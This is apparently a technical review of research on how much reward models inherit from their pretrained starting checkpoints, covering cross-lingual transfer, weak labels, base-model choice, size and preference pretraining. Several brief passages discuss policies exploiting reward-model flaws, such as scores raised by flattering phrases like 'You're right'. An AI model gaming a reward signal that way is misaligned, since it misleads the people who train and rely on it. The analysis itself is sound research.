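Good accuracy from a small head shows that a frozen model contains useful features but doesn't identify them. In the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) tried to identify the features in a reward model with about seven billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on human choices between chatbot responses. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a web address or an apology.

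The study trained autoencoders on six layers, with 32,000 features each. It then took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest differences in reward, used a linear approximation to estimate how much each feature affected the score, and checked the 300 strongest by removing them one at a time. On one response, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02.

Several features that raised or lowered the reward had little to do with answer quality. The reward model penalised web addresses heavily. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Removing the matching features moved the scores back in the expected direction but usually closed only part of the gap, so the features caused some of the change in reward but usually not all of it.

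The post also proposes that most of these features were "already learned in pretraining" and that preference training mainly reuses and recombines them. Riggs labels this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. The experiment could not test it because the autoencoders were trained only on the finished reward model. A test would require looking for the same features in GPT-J before preference training.

A reader counted the training pairs in which only one response contained the string "https://". That response was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199. The reward model could therefore have learned to penalise links from the labels alone. A network with random weights could also have learned to detect links from those labels, since a fixed string of characters is very easy to learn from a thousand examples. Features like this are weak evidence for the benefit of starting from a pretrained model,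 even if GPT-J already had them. A feature that is hard to learn from labels, such as one that responds to factual errors, would be better evidence. Riggs also describes the study's reward model as weak, so newer ones may rely on less superficial features.

### Preferences learned in one language and tested in another

Tests across languages come closest to isolating what a reward model inherits. Preference data written entirely in English can't teach a model Korean. If a reward model trained on that data judges Korean answers well, it must rely on its starting checkpoint or on clues that are the same in every language, such as length, digits and program code.

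Wu and colleagues started from mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, and trained a separate reward model in each of German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained each one on between 7,700 and 14,000 human ratings of summaries as good or bad, then tested it in all six languages. Averaged over the test languages, always guessing the more common rating is right 59.1 per cent of the time, and a rule based on length is right 59.6 per cent of the time. The reward models averaged 70.2 per cent in the language they were trained in and 66.7 per cent in the others. About two thirds of the improvement over guessing therefore remained when the language changed, and length can't account for it. The articles came from different sources in different languages, so a change of genre may explain some of the loss.

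The transferred reward models also helped improve summaries. When people compared Spanish summaries with those of a model that had only had supervised training, they preferred the ones picked by an English reward model 67.4 per cent of the time and those picked by a Spanish one 69.0 per cent. With reinforcement learning, the English reward model did better, at 65.9 per cent against 62.7 for the Spanish one. Each figure rests on only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the differences between the two reward models may be chance, but in every pairing of languages that people judged, they preferred the summaries produced with a reward model more than half the time.

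Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model from another language may be harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a policy that writes Spanish can learn to use them, but it would rarely write the English words that an English reward model overrates. Their evidence is weak. Counts of the individual words in a summary explained 65 per cent of the variation in scores when the reward model worked in its own language and 63 per cent when it did not. But if they are right, the quality of the final summaries depends partly on which errors a policy can exploit, so the reward model's accuracy is a better guide to what it inherited.

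In this experiment, a language's share of mT5's pretraining text did not predict how well its reward model worked in other languages, and neither did any feature of grammar or sound. However, all six languages are fairly well represented in pretraining data, so their shares may have varied too little to show an effect.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, kept the content of the preference data the same across languages by machine-translating 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each version, starting from instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters, and tested them on a translation of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table compares reward models trained on English pairs with those trained on pairs in the test language.

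| Test language | Llama, trained in that language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in that language | Qwen, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Training in English gave the higher average every time, but not the higher score on every task. On Chinese reasoning problems, the English-trained Llama model scored 79.3 per cent and the Chinese-trained one 52.6, but on ordinary Chinese chat the English-trained model scored 14 points lower. Translation errors in the training data may explain much of the English advantage, particularly for mathematics and code, where a small error can make a right answer wrong. The reasoning category also includes programming, which looks much the same in every language. The result is therefore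 good evidence that preferences transfer across languages, but weaker evidence that English is an especially good language to learn them in.

Hong and colleagues explain the results by how far training changes the pretrained representations. They took the last hidden states for the same passage in five languages, stacked them into a matrix, and calculated

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σ's are the matrix's singular values, largest first. If all five versions point in the same direction, f is 1, and if they are entirely distinct and equally strong, it is 0.2. Training on English pairs left f close to its value in the original model, while training on Korean pairs raised it the most.

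The reward models with the higher f did worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if transfer worked simply because a sentence and its translation have the same representation. Hong and colleagues conclude that a multilingual model's representations keep useful distinctions between languages, which a reward model should preserve. Their evidence is only a correlation across two starting models and five training languages. They also compared the token embeddings of the two multilingual models with those of two models pretrained mainly on English, and found that only the mainly English models treated English tokens very differently from other tokens. Training reward models on all four and testing them in Korean would have shown more directly what multilingual pretraining contributes.

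Transfer is far from complete even in strong reward models. ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that Hong and colleagues also tested, scored 90.4 per cent in English but 80.1 in Spanish and 69.6 in Chinese. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 25 reward models on about 2,900 items in 23 languages. Compared with English, reward models with a head lost more than 8 per cent on average, and the worst lost more than 13 per cent. Generative ones lost 3 per cent on average and 6 at most.

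The generative group included GPT-4 Turbo and other large models, so size may explain part of this difference. Two models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B, prompted to act as a judge, and URM-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a reward head, had almost the same average, 76.6 and 76.2 per cent. But Gemma's scores stayed between 74.3 and 77.8 in all 23 languages, whereas URM's ranged from 64.0 in Hebrew to 79.8 in Spanish. The two come from different model families, so other differences between them could also explain this. Still, the result fits the idea that a reward head trained largely on English preferences can fail to make full use of a language model's knowledge of other languages.

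Unlike Wu and colleagues, Gureja and colleagues found that reward models tend to do better in languages with more available data. Averaged over all models, scores were highest in Portuguese, at 68.7 per cent, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8 per cent. Some of the loss comes from the test's translations, since using a better translation system raised scores by one to three points.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and unreliable labels

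Like language, difficulty poses a problem because people can reliably label answers to easy questions but may not be able to judge answers to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposes training an evaluator only on easy tasks, with labels either for each step of a solution or for its outcome. The evaluator scores solutions to harder tasks, for which there are no human labels. Its scores can be used to rerank a model's candidate solutions or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

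Two things could explain this kind of transfer. Checking a step may involve much the same skill in easy and hard problems, in which case a network could learn it from the easy labels. Or pretraining may have already taught the model the harder material, and the easy labels only train it to express that knowledge. Telling these apart would require varying how much hard material the model saw in pretraining while keeping the easy labels the same. If transfer to hard tasks fell when that material was missing, inherited knowledge would be the better explanation.

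The proposal assumes that the labels on easy tasks are good. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labels are unreliable. They trained a weak model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and fine-tuned a stronger pretrained model on those predictions. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

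recovered share = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the student 62 and the ceiling 70, the recovered share is 20 per cent.

In reward modelling, the strong models recovered little of the gap, which is an important limit on the argument from inherited knowledge. The stronger model started from better weights and predicted preferences more accurately when trained on correct labels, but training on weak labels produced little of that improvement. One plausible reason is that a weak model's mistakes follow patterns. Random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a strong model can learn systematic ones, which may be easier to reproduce than the preference behind the labels.

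In *Reusing Embeddings*, small heads trained on frozen embeddings still performed well with up to 45 per cent of labels wrong, but a formula had generated those errors at random, with more of them on close pairs. The heads may not be as robust to errors from human labellers who share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Preferences that depend on the request

The best response often depends on what the user asked for, but most of these tests assume that one of the two responses is simply better. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this dependence with a benchmark of 1,097 items. Each item has four responses to the same task, written in styles that vary in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Each response has a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. For example, one item about the meaning of "armed robbery" pairs a terse, formal response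 with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

This design removes the advantage of rules such as "prefer the longer answer". Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would always choose the same response and be right exactly 25 per cent of the time. In pairwise comparisons it would score 50 per cent.

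Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and judging methods. The best reward model with a head, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right response out of four 49.16 per cent of the time and was right on 69.97 per cent of pairs. The highest four-way score was 49.27 per cent, from Qwen3-235B, a far larger general-purpose model prompted to rank the responses. Both models scored well above what a model could achieve by ignoring the request, so reward models do respond to what the user wants, but both picked a wrong response out of four about half the time.

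Size made less difference than one might expect if the smaller models mainly lacked knowledge. Qwen3-235B beat the best judge built on a 7-billion-parameter model by only 5.5 points on the four-way choice. When the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, Qwen3-235B kept the same ranking of the four responses in only 16 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for the Skywork model. How a model turns its representation into a score therefore seems to matter as well as the representation itself. A comparison of two Tülu 3 models with the same backbone also suggests this. The one with a reward head got 39 per cent of the four-way choices right, while the one trained directly on preferences without a head got 31 per cent.

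Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the researchers inspected only a fifth of the data by hand, so some items may have no clear right answer and the highest achievable score could be well below 100 per cent. Pretrained models may also have the necessary features despite the low scores, because most preference data reward general quality and so do little to teach a reward model to connect the style of a response with the wording of a request. Training a small head on frozen embeddings with pairs like those in RMGAP would help to test this. If the head did well on new items, the features were already there and training on ordinary preference data had not made use of them.

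## How the choice of starting checkpoint changes accuracy

If reward models get much of their ability from pretraining, a better pretrained model should make a better reward model. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning different language models on the same preference data, though none of these experiments includes a model trained from scratch.

The results are also useful in practice, because most people consider only a few starting checkpoints. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench started from Llama 3 models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 either shared a starting model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

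### Forty chat models and one small dataset

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, compared 40 chat models with 0.5 billion to 10 billion parameters. They trained two reward models from each. They trained one on choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained the other by regression to predict people's ratings of largely the same responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and used a weighted sum of its predictions as the final score. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model so that none was disadvantaged by a rate chosen for another.

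They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories and averages the accuracy across them. Its labels seem reliable. When three annotators judged 50 of the pairs that the best reward models most often got wrong, their majority vote agreed with 98 per cent of the labels.

The table compares the best Llama 3 start in each size group with the best start of any kind.

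| Size group | Loss | Best Llama 3 start | Best start overall | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
| Over 6 billion | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |
| Under 3 billion | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
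| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| Over 6 billion | Regression | Llama 3 8B, 84.3 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 3.8 |

Ahrabian and colleagues describe these as gains of up to 14 per cent, meaning percentage points. The largest gain is partly due to model size, since Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. But Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is much closer in size to the Llama model, still beat it by 11 points with the Bradley-Terry loss. Picking the best of a dozen noisy scores also exaggerates the gain somewhat.

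The noise may be considerable, because which starting checkpoints do well often depends on the loss. Across the 40 models, the correlation between the two sets of published scores is only about 0.37. Falcon3 10B came third with regression, at 85.9, but was in the bottom fifth with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, at 57.7. The regression models averaged about 13 points more, and Ahrabian and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry training was less stable and overfitted more. The choice of starting checkpoint clearly matters, but on a dataset this small, one that works well with regression can work poorly with Bradley-Terry.

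Every model in the comparison was already instruction-tuned, so a high score could come from better pretraining, better instruction tuning or earlier preference training.

### More pretraining, and better benchmark scores

Comparing three generations of Qwen models comes closer to testing the effect of pretraining, because the same company released similar sizes each time while greatly increasing the amount of pretraining text.

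| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 2.4 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 12 | 61.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 2.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 7 | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4 | 75.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7 | 81.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

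At the two larger sizes, reward models built on the newest generation did much better than those built on the oldest, with either loss. At the smallest size, the regression score fell even though the amount of pretraining text rose more than sevenfold, perhaps because a model that small cannot learn much more. The results are consistent with better pretraining making better reward models, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining, since the later models probably also had better text and better instruction tuning. The amount of text also doesn't explain the differences between families. Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion tokens, beat Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 15 trillion, with both losses.

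Ahrabian and colleagues also checked whether a language model's scores on 33 common benchmarks predict how good a reward model it will make. Several correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. (The chat accuracies that the researchers mention here match the regression results, so the correlations may not hold for Bradley-Terry models.)

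High correlations are expected in this group because the largest model has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models tend to do better on almost any test. Correlations within each size group would have been more informative. A correlation of 0.8 also leaves 36 per cent of the variance unexplained. Even the best benchmarks were not very good at identifying the few best starting checkpoints, which is what someone choosing a checkpoint needs.

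The researchers fitted a formula to combine several measures, and it ended up using two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark, an instruction-following benchmark and the number of parameters. Averaged over lists of the top five to top ten models, the formula's picks overlapped with the true best starting models 18 per cent more than the best single benchmark's picks did. However, the researchers fitted the final formula to all 40 models and apparently measured the overlap on the same models, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Scores on the instruction-following and safety benchmarks also depend heavily on training after pretraining, so the formula is more useful for choosing a checkpoint than for explaining what pretraining contributes.

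To look at pretraining more directly, Ahrabian and colleagues estimated what each model had read. They took a million documents from code repositories, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site, and calculated

S = (1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens, up to 2,048 per document. A model should predict text from its own pretraining more accurately, so a high score suggests that its pretraining data included the document or similar ones. Adding the average score for each source to the formula reduced its mean error from 3.2 to 1.7 points.

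This is suggestive, but a model can also score highly because it predicts text well in general, so the improvement might reflect the quality of pretraining rather than its contents. Some of the improvement may also come from overfitting, since there were about ten inputs and only 40 models.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned starts

A cleaner comparison holds pretraining fixed and varies the training that follows. The Tülu 3 project started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and released a checkpoint after each of three stages: supervised instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ahrabian and colleagues used regression to turn the pretrained model and the three later checkpoints into reward models.

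| Start | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| After supervised tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| After DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Supervised tuning raised the average by 11.3 points from 72.9, which the paper reports as a gain of 15.5 per cent. About four fifths of the gain came from Safety and Chat Hard, a set of more difficult chat comparisons, while the ordinary Chat score hardly changed. Ahrabian and colleagues think the tuning data contained many examples related to those two categories. If so, part of the gain came from extra training on the subjects the benchmark tests.

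The later stages then lowered the average by four points in total, mostly through drops in Reasoning and Chat Hard. Reasoning fell even though the last stage was meant to improve mathematics, but 69 per cent of that category is about code. The researchers suggest that training towards human preferences slightly damages other abilities. Their other results are less clear, since a reward model built on Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2, within a point of the best Tülu starting checkpoint.

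With the Bradley-Terry loss, the supervised checkpoint again did best, at 62.1 against 58.6 and 58.8 for the later two, but the category scores changed differently. From the supervised to the final checkpoint, Chat rose from 65.4 to 78.5, while Chat Hard fell from 53.9 to 38.6. That is well below chance, so the last reward model preferred the wrong answers to hard questions more often than not. It had probably learned to rely on some surface feature that helps with easy pairs but misleads with hard ones. The published Bradley-Terry results don't include the pretrained checkpoint, so only the regression results support the 11.3-point gain.

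*RewardBench 2* includes a similar comparison with much more preference data and the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward models were trained from seven starting checkpoints on two combined datasets, of 270,000 and 80,000 pairs. In five of the benchmark's six domains, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the differences among right answers.

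| Start | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tülu, supervised tuning | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu, after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu, after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
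| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Pretrained Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Reward models that started from instruction-tuned checkpoints were again more accurate than those that started from pretrained ones, but by a smaller margin. Supervised tuning in the Tülu series closed 9 per cent of the gap between the pretrained checkpoint's score and a perfect score, compared with 42 per cent in the experiment by Ahrabian and colleagues. The two Instruct models gained more, but about half of their gain came from the Ties domain. Averaged over the other five domains, the advantage of instruction tuning was 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

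The average also did not fall after supervised tuning. But with either preference dataset alone, the two later Tülu checkpoints scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower, so the damage that Ahrabian and colleagues found may be real but small enough for more data to repair. Differences of this size could also come from how the researchers chose their runs. They searched for good settings mostly on the supervised checkpoint and reported the best run for each starting checkpoint, which gave the supervised checkpoint more chances at a high score.

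The two pretrained rows are the most relevant to the original question because they compare two kinds of pretraining without instruction tuning. Qwen led by 3.3 points on average, but nearly all of that came from Ties and mathematics, and Llama was ahead on Factuality and Focus. Qwen's lead in mathematics remained after instruction tuning. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in mathematics, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9. A strength of the starting model therefore seems to carry over to the reward model in the same subject, which is better evidence of inheritance than a correlation between overall scores.

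Which starting checkpoint scores highest can depend on the preference data. When trained on only the smaller dataset, the reward model started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 64.5, and the one started from the supervised Tülu checkpoint scored 66.7. When trained on both datasets, the Qwen model scored 73.3 and the Tülu model scored 68.2.

Earlier work suggested that the choice between pretrained and instruction-tuned starts makes little difference. Chaudhari and colleagues trace this to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They report that Ouyang and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets and found it only slightly better than a pretrained or a supervised start. That result is about a third kind of start, but it implies that the other two performed similarly.

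Several differences could reconcile this with the newer results. One is the test used, because the pretrained Llama start was only 1.4 points behind the supervised one on ordinary Chat pairs. A comparison on everyday requests would therefore find little difference even today. Another is the amount of preference data, because a reward model with few labels may need instruction tuning to learn what a good answer looks like, while one with hundreds of thousands can learn more of this from the labels. Instruction tuning has also changed since 2022 and now often includes safety examples and difficult conversations.

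Nobody seems to have separated these explanations. An experiment could partly do so by training reward models from both starting checkpoints on increasing amounts of the same preference data and tracking the accuracy gap in each category.

### Model size and better preference data

Larger language models have learned more from pretraining, so size is another rough measure of how much a reward model inherits. Stiennon and colleagues studied the effect of reward model size in summarisation in 2020, and Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which larger reward models agreed better with people. They also report that Ouyang and colleagues found very large reward models unstable and prone to overfitting, and got good results with one 30 times smaller than the policy.

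Comparisons between model sizes often change the model family too. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports accuracies of 58.9 per cent for a reward model built on Pythia 410M, 71.7 per cent for one built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 72.0 per cent for one built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Nearly doubling the size of the Llama model added only 0.3 points. The Pythia model scored 12.8 points below the smaller Llama model, but the two differ in family and instruction tuning as well as size.

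*RewardBench 2* has cleaner comparisons. With the combined preference data, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score from 68.2 to 72.2 for reward models started from supervised Tülu checkpoints, and from 72.8 to 76.1 for those started from Llama Instruct checkpoints. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Tülu checkpoint with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct added 4.6 points, more than either increase in size.

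Better preference data can matter more than model size. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools where needed. Several language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, looked for pairs resembling the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times. In the last stage, reward models and language models filtered and relabelled tens of millions of other pairs without human help.

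A reward model built on Qwen3 1.7B with this data averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The smaller model scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks, but about five points lower on RewardBench and eight lower on RewardBench 2.

Larger reward models scored higher when trained on the same data. The Qwen3 reward models scored 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. The model family also mattered. On *RewardBench 2*, the new reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 78.4. An older Skywork reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.1. The new data and any other changes in training therefore added 11 points for Llama, about twice the 5.7-point gap between the new Llama and Qwen3 models.

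All the small models were pretrained, and much of their preference data came from the judgements of stronger language models, so these results don't mean that pretraining matters less than people thought. To measure how far such labels can replace a strong starting checkpoint, researchers would have to train a much weaker model on the same 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues also found that reward models that improve from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench often do no better on other benchmarks. This weakens the comparison of 40 chat models, which relied on RewardBench alone. Most of the best regression models scored between 80 and 88, so their ranking might well change on another test.

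### When the most accurate start trains a worse policy

The best starting checkpoint also depends on how people will use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* tested several reward models with both best-of-16 sampling and PPO, using a supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B as the policy. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before PPO.

One reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and six others started from the same checkpoint as the policy. All seven were trained on the larger of the two preference datasets. The Llama-based model was the most accurate, scoring 69.4 on the benchmark against 49.8 to 60.0 for the others, and it was also the best at picking responses. But the policy trained on its scores with PPO reached only 56.4, while the policies trained with the less accurate reward models all reached about 60. Two more Llama-based reward models, trained on both datasets, were even more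 accurate, at 71.9 and 72.9, and produced policies that scored 55.8 and 54.5.

The researchers conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. Shared pretraining was evidently not enough, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. It is unclear why the training stages after pretraining make such a difference. It may be partly because reward models slightly favour text from their own model family. A reward model that starts from the policy's checkpoint may also represent the policy's responses more accurately.

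The evidence comes from three mismatched reward models and a single policy. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy with both kinds of reward model would show whether the match between reward model and policy matters, or whether reward models built on Llama Instruct are easier to exploit.

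## A second pretraining stage made for reward models

Two starting checkpoints usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what pretraining contributed. Some researchers avoid this problem by adding one training stage, designed for reward modelling, to an ordinary pretrained language model. They then train this model and a copy that skipped the stage on the same preference data, and compare the two. The added stage needs no hired labellers because its data come from internet votes or language models. Both models have had ordinary pretraining, so these experiments measure what the extra stage adds, but not what a reward model would lose by starting from random weights.

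### Forum votes and reverted edits

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called the added stage "preference model pretraining". They started from seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and collected about 8.3 million comparisons from public websites. The question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers, ranked by upvotes and by whether the asker had accepted them. Another 1.1 million pairs were Reddit threads that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as better.

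The loss for each pair was

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

which is the Bradley-Terry loss written another way, plus a language-modelling loss on the better text, without which the stage transferred poorly. Training on the language-modelling loss alone worked about as well as skipping the stage, so the benefit did not come simply from reading more forum posts.

Askell and colleagues also found that pretraining on labelled texts worked better than pretraining directly on rankings. They put a label in front of each text and trained the model to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A" if A was the better text of its pair, and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B" if B was the worse one. Models pretrained this way were on average 5 points more accurate than models pretrained on rankings after fine-tuning on 500 pairs from a new task, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000 pairs. They suggest this is because ranking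 places every text on a single scale, which fine-tuning has to undo if the new task orders texts differently.

A small artificial experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary order, pretrained models on scrambled versions of that order, and then taught them the correct one. Models pretrained on more scrambled orders needed more comparisons to learn it, and those given the most scrambled order did worse than a model with no such pretraining. An added stage can therefore do harm if its preferences conflict strongly with those the reward model learns later.

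To measure the benefit on real tasks, they fine-tuned models with and without the stage on comparisons of summaries, the HellaSwag common-sense test, and five sets of moral judgements. With 500 pairs, the stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The paper shows the size of these gains only in graphs. The tests used held-out data from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, so they show that the stage reduces the number of labels needed, but not that it helps out of distribution.

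Some of the benefit can come from a shortcut. In one variant, a language model rewrote the worse comment in each Reddit pair, so that only the worse comments were machine-written. Models trained on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on the moral judgements. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries are machine-written, but none of the moral judgements are. The models had probably learned to detect machine-written text, which doesn't help in RLHF, where a language model writes every response.

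### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

Four years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how far this kind of training scales in *WorldPM*. To choose a data source, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. StackExchange gave the highest RewardBench score, 84.4 per cent, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3 per cent, even though most of RewardBench has nothing to do with mathematics. Training on judgements of mathematical answers evidently teaches a pretrained model much about judging other answers.

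They then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a single pass over about 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked the loss on a dozen test sets. The results depended on the kind of test.

On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as a fluent answer with a false fact inserted or one that strays from the question, the loss fell steadily with more training at every model size. Six other tests have checkable answers, in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of these, the 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. All the models were trained on the same votes, so the votes alone can't explain the difference. The largest model may have learned more of the relevant facts and methods in pretraining, or it may have learned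 more from each pair.

On tests of opinion, more training didn't help at any model size, and the loss sometimes rose. The judges in these tests were users of a public chatbot site, trained annotators and GPT-4. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because the models came to rely less on length as training went on, while chatbot users and GPT-4 still tend to reward longer answers. StackExchange voters generally favour longer answers too, and the models learned this first. Early in training, they were right on 82 per cent of pairs in which the longer answer had won but on only 57 per cent of the others. Accuracy on the first group then stayed level while accuracy on the second rose.

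An experiment with best-of-256 sampling fits this account. The responses picked by the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving until about 10 million training pairs when scored by an automatic judge whose instructions ask for concise answers, but were best at 0.6 million when scored by a judge without that instruction. Style cannot be the whole explanation, though, because further training still brought no improvement on the opinion tests after the researchers corrected them for length and formatting, even though the largest model then did better than the 7-billion one on most of them. The researchers leave this as an open question.

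They also report that the largest model's training loss suddenly dropped at about 12.6 million pairs, which they call a "moment of epiphany". They suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences, but a sudden drop in one training run is weak evidence for that.

In the experiment most relevant to this question, Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the added pretraining stage on three preference datasets of very different sizes. For each reward model, the table shows the plain average of the 18 accuracy scores they published, corrected for length and formatting.

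| Preference data | 7B, without stage | 7B, with stage | 72B, without stage | 72B, with stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

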